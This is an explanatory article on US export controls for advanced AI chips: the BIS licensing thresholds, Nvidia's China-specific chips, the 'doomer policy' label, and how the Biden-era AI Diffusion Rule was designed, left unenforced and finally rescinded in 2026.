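# The "doomer policy" argument against US AI chip export controls, and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

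## What are AI chip export controls, and what does "doomer" mean in this dispute?

The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run large AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD. The Biden administration introduced these controls in October 2022, when it blocked most sales to China. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export such chips to most of the world. The second Trump administration's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. Nvidia and several Trump administration officials came to describe the controls as the work of "doomers", a label they applied to people who fear that advanced AI could end in catastrophe and to the movement and foundations that back them.

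Whether "doomer policy" is a fair description of the chip export controls depends partly on how the controls work, which is a matter of law and chip specifications, and partly on what "doomer" means, since the word covers people who agree on little.

### Why a government can control chips

Developing large AI models takes data, algorithms and compute, the processing power that chips supply. Anyone who has the data and algorithms can send a copy across a border in seconds, but chips have to be manufactured and shipped, and very few companies can make good ones.

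According to *The United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, a 2023 note in the American Journal of International Law, making a chip can take two months and thousands of steps, in plants that cost billions of dollars and use single machines that can cost more than a hundred million. Only a handful of firms write the design software, design the chips, build the machines or run the plants for the chips used in supercomputers and AI. At the time, the United States made 12 per cent of the world's chips and none of the most advanced ones.

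American leverage therefore lay mostly outside the factories. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) named four chokepoints where US companies dominated in October 2022: AI chip designs, chip design software, chipmaking machines, and the components of those machines. CSIS cited an outside estimate that Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China. Nvidia owed part of that share to its programming platform, CUDA, because customers who leave have to solve many software problems that CUDA already solves for free.

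The size of training runs also helps the controls work. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes thousands of advanced processors and memory chips working together, as CSIS noted in *Where the Chips Fall*, a later guide to the controls. A few smuggled chips are not enough to train one. Bulk smuggling is still a real problem, and CSIS cited press investigations that found some orders above $100 million.

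### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has a number and a technical description. The BIS rule of 7 October 2022, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, added entry 3A090 for high-performance chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them.

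Once a chip is on the list, anyone who wants to ship it to the destinations BIS specifies, in this case China, must apply for a licence. For most applications under the new chip controls, BIS chose a review policy of "presumption of denial", meaning that officials refuse unless the applicant gives them strong reason to approve. CSIS called the result "de jure a new license requirement but de facto a ban".

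Officials can loosen the review policy without changing the list. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing direct exports of some chips to China case by case, though exporters still need a licence, according to Compute Law Blog's *Export control compliance for running advanced AI chips*.

Most of the chips in question never enter the United States, because factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make them. BIS regulates them through its foreign direct product rules, which apply US export law to a chip made abroad if the chip, or the equipment that made it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. CSIS observed that every advanced chip factory in the world depended on US machinery. A Chinese company that designs a powerful AI chip therefore cannot just have a Taiwanese factory make it, since the factory would risk losing access to American machines. The rules have a limit, as the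 journal note points out, because Dutch and Japanese firms could in principle build chipmaking machines with no US technology in them and sell those to China. Washington therefore needed the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt controls too, and both reportedly agreed.

The controls cover all of China, including civilian buyers. BIS justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and military industry, which in its view made it hard to tell what an item was for. The Obama administration had tried a narrower control in 2015, when it barred Intel from selling high-end processors to China's National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university kept building leading supercomputers with the barred chips, which it got through shell companies. The harms BIS listed in 2022 were Chinese work on nuclear weapons, hypersonic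 missiles and electronic warfare, faster military decisions, and the surveillance of citizens.

### The thresholds, and the chips that Nvidia built around them

Under the 2022 rule, a seller needed a licence only if a chip met two thresholds. First, the chip's trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to equal at least 4,800. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800, as does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Second, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips had to reach 600 gigabytes a second. BIS wanted to catch chips that work in large networked clusters and, on CSIS's reading, to spare the processors in games consoles.

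The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so Nvidia could legally sell China chips that failed one. It built the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers as versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. The A800's links ran at 400 gigabytes a second. Both chips were still very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s (CSIS, 2025).

BIS answered in October 2023 with a revision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after it had learned that chips outside the 2022 rule could train AI models nearly as well as those inside it. It dropped the link-speed test. It renamed the processing measure "total processing performance" and defined it more carefully, and it added "performance density", which is that figure divided by the area of the chip, in square millimetres. For chips designed or marketed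 for data centres, the new limits were these:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Consequence for a sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which can object |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, which can object |

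The density test stops buyers from getting round the rule by buying more, smaller chips. A chip with a performance of 1,600 on about 270 square millimetres of silicon is as dense as one with 4,800 on about 810, and three of the smaller chips linked together roughly match the larger one. CSIS's guide describes the revision as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, which is slightly inaccurate. BIS kept 4,800 as a limit for any chip and applied the lower figure only to dense ones.

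Nvidia (2023) told investors in a filing that the revision covered the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. The company expected the rule to take effect in thirty days, but a week later it disclosed that the government had applied the restrictions immediately, Fortune (2023) reported. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defence forum that if a company redesigned a chip to get around the limits and enable Chinese AI work, "I'm going to control it the very next day." BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries to stop chips reaching China through them. It presumed approval for most of those countries, unless the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

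A data-centre chip could still fall outside all four rows of the table if its performance stayed below 2,400 and its density below 3.2. Nvidia made the H20 to fit within those limits by adapting the Hopper architecture it had used in the H100, according to heise online's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*. On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 too, and for other chips with comparable memory or link speeds. This restored link speed as a criterion, which BIS had dropped in 2023. The order also covered AMD's MI308, and Nvidia took a charge of $5.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025). President Trump loosened the policy in December 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor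 Chips* (2026) noted.

### Doomers, effective altruists and China hawks

Before the argument about AI, people used "doomer" for those who expected economic or ecological collapse. In this dispute it means someone who thinks advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The term is usually derogatory, and few people use it for themselves. It can cover both a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at a few per cent and an activist who thinks disaster is nearly certain.

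The AI safety movement is a loose community of researchers, charities and company staff who try to prevent large-scale harm from advanced AI, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. It overlaps with effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Some effective altruists prioritize catastrophic risk from AI, while others fund malaria nets or farm animal welfare. Many people who worry about AI have no connection to EA.

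The link critics cite most often is funding. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been a large donor to AI safety work. In 2019, it also supplied most of the founding money for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies technology and national security.

Compute governance is the idea, common in AI safety circles, that governments can steer AI by monitoring or restricting access to chips. Export licences are one way to do this. Governments could also require reports of large training runs, check who rents computing power from cloud companies, or require devices that reveal a chip's location. Export controls don't restrict data centres inside the US, but someone whose main fear is losing control of AI has as much reason to worry about a data centre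 in Texas as one in Shanghai.

China hawks favour a hard line towards China on security and technology, regardless of their views on AI risk. McGuire (2025), a former official who worked on export controls at the White House and the State Department, made this kind of case to a House subcommittee, calling controls on chips and chipmaking equipment one of Washington's most powerful tools in its technological competition with China and critical to American leadership in AI. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), then Republican-led, approved of both the Trump and Biden White Houses overseeing BIS more firmly, and urged Congress to make those efforts last.

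People support chip controls for different reasons, so a person's support is weak evidence of what that person expects from AI. Some want to hamper the Chinese military. Others have commercial reasons, since an American AI company that competes with Chinese developers for customers gains if its rivals have fewer chips. Safety advocates may hope that fewer companies and governments will be able to build dangerous systems, or that the leading developers will have more time to be careful. Many people hold two of these reasons at once. The same concerns can also lead people to oppose the controls. Some safety advocates fear that the controls feed an arms race and make an agreement with Beijing less likely. Some hawks would rather keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and Nvidia has an obvious commercial reason to oppose the controls.

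Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence that a policy comes from fear of runaway AI. When BIS revised the rule in 2023, it wrote of "frontier AI" and of large models "with capabilities of concern", phrases that AI safety researchers also use. But it was concerned about better weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and Chinese military superiority, which a defence planner could worry about without any interest in runaway AI.

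### Two separate claims

Calling the export controls "doomer policy" implies both that AI safety advocates brought them about and that they are bad policy. People on both sides often treat proof of one claim as proof of the other.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, mainly argues that the controls will encourage Chinese alternatives and shut US companies out of the market (Fortune, August 2025). CSIS had laid out the reasoning in 2022, when a narrower restriction on Nvidia and AMD became public. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and they could not improve without customers, so a ban would give them the customers they needed. CSIS thought this was a sound objection to a ban on chip sales alone, but replied that the October rule also cut China off from the software and machines it would need to make competitive chips. Whether that reply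 has held up depends on what Chinese factories can produce, not on whether effective altruists or the Pentagon wrote the rule.

People disagree about what DeepSeek's R1 shows about the merits of the controls. Critics see a first-rate Chinese model as a sign that the controls failed. Supporters answer that DeepSeek trained it on a chip that BIS had not yet restricted, so the rules should be tighter. Neither interpretation helps establish who proposed the controls. That would take other evidence, such as who wrote the early proposals, who held the relevant government posts and who funded those people's earlier research.

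A rule's origin bears on its merit only when the rule depends on the assumption that superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, is a few years away. Anyone who rejects that assumption then has a good reason to reject the rule. The reasons BIS published for the China controls in 2022 and 2023 concern weapons, intelligence gathering and surveillance, and a reader can judge them without any view on superintelligence.

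## What would the AI Diffusion Rule have done?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted chip sales to China in 2022 and 2023 to keep out even small quantities, because it thought Chinese military and intelligence services could make good use of a few advanced processors. With the AI Diffusion Rule, it turned to large quantities going almost anywhere else. The official text, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, and gave exporters until 15 May to comply with most of it. They never had to comply, because BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

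The rule set a worldwide licence requirement for all chips powerful or dense enough that BIS already presumed it would deny licences to sell them to China. Weaker chips such as the H20 were not covered. BIS made exceptions for the sales it wanted to allow, mostly based on where the buyer was headquartered.

### Partners, embargoed countries and the middle group

The rule gave the easiest terms to companies from the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose places whose governments already had measures to stop chips leaking to third countries, and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that served American and allied interests. A company from one of these places could import as many chips as it liked for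 use anywhere within the group if it signed a one-off certificate. The certificate promised that the company would not pass the chips to outsiders or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

BIS still presumed denial of license applications for exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It treated the foreign subsidiaries of companies from those places the same way.

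That left about 120 countries, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025). This middle group included India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and Poland. Most of the rule's complexity was in its terms for these countries.

### How much the middle group could buy

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP) because chips differ in power. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave rough equivalents in "advanced GPUs". Dividing the TPP limits by those equivalents gives about 15,825 TPP a chip, close to the score of Nvidia's H100 under the BIS formula. An allowance would have covered half as many chips if each were twice as powerful.

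| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100-class chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, total for 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gives Washington security assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, second quarter of 2025 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
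| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to be small enough for the exemption, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. Exempt orders did not count against the country's cap. The exemption's size limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not raise it by ordering through subsidiaries. A separate exception let private manufacturers import chips to build into servers, or to store, before shipping them to customers outside the embargoed countries. Those chips did not count against the cap either.

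Anyone who wanted more needed a licence. BIS presumed approval until the chips it had licensed for a country since the start of 2025 totalled 790 million TPP. All the ordinary buyers in the country shared that allowance, which had to last three years. Above it, BIS applied a "policy of denial", which was on paper stricter than the presumption of denial it applied to China.

A data-centre operator could avoid the country cap by becoming a "validated end user", a company that BIS had vetted in advance. National status of this kind was open to companies from any country outside the embargoed group, and each authorisation covered one country. Each company had its own ceiling, which rose in steps from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to eight times that in 2027. BIS set these ceilings about twelve months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models.

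Only companies from the United States and the partner countries could apply for universal status, which gave them a single approval covering sites around the world. A universal operator could put no more than 7 per cent of its total AI computing power in any one middle-group country, and no more than 25 per cent in all of them together. American universal operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. Chips belonging to either kind of operator did not count against the host country's cap (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025).

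In return, BIS set 19 guidelines for these operators, which appear in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the regulatory text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. Operators had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its most sensitive unclassified cloud systems. Their server rooms could not have windows. They needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm that brought a response within 15 minutes. They also had to count their chips for BIS twice a year, vet staff for past work with the Chinese state, and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. An applicant for national status had to explain how it could prove that its chips were still in the right country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

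### An order for 60,000 chips

If the rule had been in force in June 2025, a Warsaw-based cloud company might have ordered 60,000 H100-class chips for a data centre in Poland. At 15,825 TPP each, the chips would have totalled 949.5 million TPP, 20 per cent more than Poland's entire three-year allowance.

At 1,700 chips a year, the company would need 35 years to get all its chips through the small-order exception. Under an ordinary licence, BIS would approve just under 50,000 chips, even if nobody else in Poland had bought any. Adding three years of small orders would bring the total to about 55,000, which is still short.

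A Polish company could split the order between two countries. BIS counted licensed chips by destination, so 30,000 in Poland and 30,000 in Portugal would fit under both countries' caps if other buyers had left enough room. It is less clear whether the company could put the chips in Germany. It could not use the partners' exception, even for a German site. If it applied for a licence instead, two of the rule's review policies would seem to apply. One presumes approval for exports to partner countries, and the other applies the caps to companies from outside those countries.

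The Polish government could also help by giving Washington assurances about protecting chips. BIS could then double the allowance to 1.58 billion TPP, and the order would fit as long as other Polish buyers had used no more than about 40,000 chips' worth. A company could ask for this in its licence application by naming the officials BIS should contact, but the timing would depend on the two governments.

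BIS designed national validated status for buyers like this one, and it wrote that it hoped the country caps would push companies to apply. The ceiling for the second quarter of 2025 was 949.5 million TPP, the exact size of the order, and it would have risen to 100,000 chips by the end of the year. The company would first have had to pass a review by several government departments and accept the guidelines. It may also have needed its government's help, because one passage of the rule makes an agreement between the two governments a condition of national status, while another only allows officials to seek assurances before granting it.

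Finally, the company could rent chips from an American or partner-country cloud firm with universal status instead of owning them. To put 60,000 chips in Poland under the 7 per cent limit, that firm would have to own the equivalent of about 857,000 worldwide. The Warsaw company could then run AI models and offer services to its own customers, though it would be renting from the kind of firm it competes with.

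The order would have been possible under the rule, but with conditions. Under both the national and the universal route, the operator could not have trained the most advanced closed models in Poland unless BIS agreed.

### The control on model weights

The rule would have been BIS's first restriction on exporting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. An exporter would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) to any country if the model was trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. BIS would have presumed denial for recipients with headquarters outside the United States and the partner countries.

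Companies from the partner countries could receive weights without a licence and store them anywhere outside Macau and the embargoed countries if they met some of the same security guidelines. The rule also covered closed models that foreign developers trained on chips subject to US rules. It did not restrict access over the internet, so a customer in Warsaw or Riyadh could still use an American model through the developer's servers.

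The rule used the amount of computation in training as a proxy for a model's capability, and the Commerce Department said it would consider better measures as they appeared. The department saw no point in a lower threshold, because models trained with less computation were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered them too. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make it significantly easier to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyber attacks. Weights are also very easy to copy, so a single theft could be impossible to reverse.

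BIS exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It knew of none above the threshold at the time, and it judged that for now their benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed their risks. A closed model was also exempt if its developer had trained it with less computation than it would take to match the best published model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. If an open model had caught up with the best closed ones, few models would have remained under control.

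A middle-group country could have trained a model above the 10^26 threshold if it had put all 50,000 chips it could license into one cluster. An H100-class chip can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so 50,000 of them running at a third of their peak speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 70 days. BIS expected the leading developers to build clusters many times larger by the end of the decade. The caps would have kept most countries some distance behind those developers, but those countries could still have trained, in BIS's words, "any AI models short of the frontier".

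### The purposes in the preamble

The preamble, in which BIS explains its reasons, starts from a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It concluded that AI models could help with military and intelligence work, lower the barriers to making weapons of mass destruction, support cyber attacks and assist mass surveillance. BIS gives the example of a model, trained on chemical or biological data, that could help an amateur weapon-maker troubleshoot.

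It then argued that chips and model weights sent to any foreign country, even an ally, carry some risk of ending up with an adversary. It cited credible press reports of Chinese companies buying chips through subsidiaries in countries that the controls did not cover. Under a worldwide licence requirement, officials could look at any large transaction and attach conditions to it.

BIS said the rule would make it harder for hostile governments to get the most advanced models or the means to make them. It would also give officials and developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safety measures, before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. Ordinary trade in chips and models could continue largely as before. The wish for more time is close to what AI safety advocates ask for, but the dangers BIS described otherwise came mostly from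 hostile states and terrorists. It came closest to discussing accidents when it quoted Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which warned that harm "could occur even without malicious intent" where AI systems lack adequate protections.

The rule was also intended to serve American industrial advantage. Its preamble cites the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which treats technological leadership as part of national security, and the White House described the limits on universal operators as a way of "keeping frontier training at home". Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS analysis, described the commercial pressure against such limits. Companies build data centres where power is cheap, infrastructure is easy to build and governments offer subsidies, but those places may not be reliably aligned with Washington, and it is hard to keep Beijing's influence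 out of them.

### The objections of early 2025

In January 2025, Nvidia published a statement against the rule by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. He called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and said it would give officials control over how American companies design and market chips, computers and even software around the world. He also said it would do nothing for US security, although it was presented as an anti-China measure.

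The complaint about complexity has considerable merit, as the Warsaw example suggests. The control on model weights was no simpler. To find out whether the rule covered a closed model, its developer might have had to estimate how much computation it would take to match the best open model. *The Parting Blow*, a note from another law firm, ArentFox Schiff, suggested that readers who found this difficult could ask BIS to classify the model for them. The drafters answered that most buyers would not have to deal with the complicated parts, because small orders and buyers in partner countries were exempt. They had also published the caps three years ahead so that companies could plan, and had delayed compliance by four months.

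The charge of secrecy is weaker. The White House said it had spent ten months consulting industry, members of both parties in Congress, and foreign allies. BIS did issue the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency takes comments, and it had received 67 comments by mid-May (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). The rule takes up 41 pages of the Federal Register, so Nvidia's page count presumably came from the more loosely spaced draft.

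Finkle also misleadingly said that the rule would control technology already widely available in gaming PCs. Some gaming cards exceeded the thresholds, including Nvidia's RTX 4090. But a licence exception already existed for chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. BIS extended it to every destination outside Macau and the embargoed countries, so a shop in Brazil, for example, could have kept importing such cards without a licence.

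The list of partners was likely to cause offence. It included only ten of the European Union's 27 members, so Germany could buy chips without limit and neighbouring Poland could not. It also left out 19 of NATO's 32 members. The rule treated countries within the EU's single market differently, although companies had built supply chains and data centres across it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had judged each government's protections against diversion and each country's technology industry, criteria separate from whether a country was an ally. In its press release, it promised access to large clusters for countries and companies that accepted its safety and security conditions. That would have helped a Polish cloud company more than the Polish government, which would still have had to negotiate for an allowance that Germany did not need.

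Nvidia also warned that the rule would weaken American competitiveness and waste the country's technological lead. Its chief executive's argument about China applies here too, since a country that cannot buy enough American chips has a reason to buy Chinese ones. The drafters thought the rule would prevent this. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and validated operators could have large numbers of American chips only if they gave up advanced Chinese ones. That looks like a reasonable answer for a country with several such operators, but it is less convincing for a country with none. Such a country's cap would have stayed at 790 million TPP through 2027, while the ceiling for each validated operator elsewhere rose eightfold. Its remaining large buyers would have been natural customers for a Chinese supplier with spare chips.

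## Why was the rule rescinded in May 2025, and what took its place?

The Trump administration inherited the Diffusion Rule a week after it took effect, and had until 15 May 2025 to decide whether companies would have to comply. By early May officials had signalled that they would repeal and replace it. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), published on 8 May, noted that the administration had reportedly made no final decision and that several factions within it were competing. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. The Commerce Department rescinded the rule on 13 May, "after a week of promises to alter the policy", according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign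 markets*.

### Two versions of one press release

BIS issued its press release in two versions, a PDF dated 12 May and a web page dated 13 May. The Commerce Department "initiated" a rescission of the rule according to the PDF, but "announced" one according to the web page. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, compared the two versions a year later in a legal decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

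"Announced" was probably the later wording. The law firm Akin, in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), wrote on 13 May that the department had "initiated" a rescission, and added on 16 May that BIS had published an updated release. In the update, BIS also promised "a regulation" to formalize the rescission, instead of a Federal Register notice. It replaced a flat warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls with a warning about "the risks" of using them.

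The Commerce Department did not formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) and AP both reported that it had. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun a rulemaking, and that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rulemaking was complete. Enforcement did change that month, because Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, had instructed his enforcement officials not to apply the rule.

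### The official reasons

BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation, imposed new requirements on companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while "keeping the technology out of the hands of our adversaries". He also rejected what he called the Biden administration's "ill-conceived and counterproductive AI policies".

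The diplomatic complaint was well supported. Carnegie, which wanted to keep a version of the tiers, reported that India and Israel had objected to being placed in the middle group. The claim about innovation was harder to assess because BIS offered no figures. The industry was also divided, with several prominent technology firms criticizing the rule and other AI companies publicly supporting it, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025).

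Neither version of the release mentions AI safety, effective altruism or fear of runaway AI. Commerce did not mention them in March 2026 either, when it called the rule "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". The link to doomers comes from statements by Nvidia and by officials such as David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. Agencies usually defend a repeal by its costs and benefits, so the omission is weak evidence of what officials privately believed about the rule's origins. But the reasons BIS gave in May 2025, even if all true, provide no grounds for calling the rule doomer policy.

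### The guidance that came with it

BIS published three guidance documents on the same day, all aimed mainly at China. Steptoe took them as a sign that the administration was changing its strategy on AI export controls without retreating from them. The controls from before January 2025 also stayed in place, as Kirkland & Ellis explained in *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025).

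The guidance on Huawei relied on General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item knowing that its production or shipment broke US export law. BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese AI chips were probably designed with American software or made on machines derived from American technology, without the necessary licences. It said it would presume that the prohibition applied to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. A company in Malaysia or Brazil that used them could therefore face US penalties, even if it had no other connection to the United States. BIS made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to test or dismantle it. The Diffusion Rule would have asked validated data-centre operators to give up such chips in return for large orders of American ones, but the new guidance applied to users generally and offered nothing in exchange.

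In the second document, BIS listed eleven warning signs of diversion, meaning the resale or rerouting of chips to forbidden buyers. They included a customer that began ordering advanced chips only after October 2022, one that gave a residential delivery address, and one whose website had different content in English and in another language. BIS also advised sellers to find out whether a buyer's ultimate parent was based in China. Sellers did not need a new licence, but those who ignored such signs would find it harder to claim later that they had not known about the diversion.

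The third document concerned companies outside China that train models for Chinese customers. An exporter might need a licence to supply chips to a data centre if the exporter knew that the operator would use them to train a model for a Chinese company and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applied to operators who already had the chips, and to Americans who helped with the training. Being aware of a high probability of such use counted as knowledge. BIS added that it could blacklist foreign companies for such work even if they had broken no rule.

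This left ordinary commercial training largely alone, and in one respect the May decision loosened the controls on China. The Diffusion Rule would have required cloud companies to treat some training of very large models as a warning that the finished weights might go abroad without a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reported that, as a result, Chinese companies could not legally buy the best chips but could apparently rent time on them in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

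### Proposals and a withdrawn draft

Five days before the announcement, Carnegie had set out four options. Washington could repair the system of tiers, try to keep nearly all advanced chips in America and under American control, repeal the rule without replacing it, or bargain with governments one by one. Carnegie preferred the first, and proposed adding the whole European Union, Israel and Switzerland to the favoured group, raising India's allowance, and scrapping the 7 per cent limit on what a trusted cloud company could put in one middle-group country. It also wanted to cut the exemption for small orders from 1,700 H100-class chips a year to about 300, because a buyer could otherwise use several shell organisations to collect large numbers of chips without review.

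Carnegie doubted that bilateral bargaining could work on a large scale. The Biden administration had taken months to help broker a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42, and the officials who would run dozens of similar negotiations were already short of time. If the rule were simply repealed, smugglers would move to another country whenever Washington put controls on a new one. Kirkland & Ellis and Steptoe both reported speculation that the Trump administration would choose bilateral deals anyway, and it reached agreements with Gulf governments that same week.

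In the government's spring 2025 regulatory agenda, BIS said it intended to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a more streamlined framework. On 26 February 2026, it sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB*, 2026).

Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* described the proposed terms. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would get quick approval. Buyers of larger quantities would need permission from Commerce before applying for a licence, and might have to accept inspections by American officials. If one operator had 200,000 or more in one country, it would have to invest in American AI infrastructure, and its government would have to give Washington security assurances. Small buyers would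 have had something like the simple licence that BIS had promised, but the draft was arguably more burdensome for large buyers than the Diffusion Rule, which had never required foreign buyers to invest in the United States.

Commerce denied that it was reviving the old rule, but confirmed that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach of the Gulf agreements. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March. A US official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

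### Still law, but unenforced

The Diffusion Rule therefore remained on the books through most of 2026. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked GAO whether the rescission counted as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and GAO before it takes effect, so that Congress can strike it down.

GAO concluded on 12 May 2026 that the planned rescission was not ripe for review, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. But it found that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted. Commerce argued that it had only used its discretion over enforcement, as the Justice Department does when it decides which offences to prosecute first. GAO replied that a policy covering every exporter had in practice suspended the regulation's duties. It also pointed to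 Commerce's prediction that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule. The government has five years to pursue violations. Companies could argue that they had relied on the press release, but it had never gone to Congress.

In June 2026 a speaker on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, said the government was not enforcing the rule's control on model weights. In April 2026 GAO had described a non-enforcement policy that covered weights as well as chips. It also cited the control as part of the Code of Federal Regulations, so an American developer that sent a covered model's weights abroad without a licence would have broken the rule, even though BIS had told its officials not to enforce it.

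The chip rules also caused confusion. On 31 May BIS confirmed that exporters needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company was located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been buying such chips without licences, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. Kirkland & Ellis had told clients a year earlier that the older restriction on these companies still applied.

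### The rule of November 2026

BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026), eighteen months after announcing the rescission. The repeal was part of an interim final rule on remote access, in which customers use chips over a network without receiving the hardware. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the interim rule. The law firm WilmerHale (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026) read this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about issuing the rule.

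The Commerce Department announced the rescission on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new regulatory requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. The department promised a replacement rule but did not issue one that day. Instead, it published guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, the use of US chips to train Chinese AI models, and ways to protect supply chains against diversion.

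Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) set out what survived:

| Part of the Diffusion Rule | Position since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for AI chips, with its country caps | Gone; narrower licence requirements replace it |
| Exceptions for partner countries and for small orders | Gone |
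| Validated status for data-centre operators | Gone |
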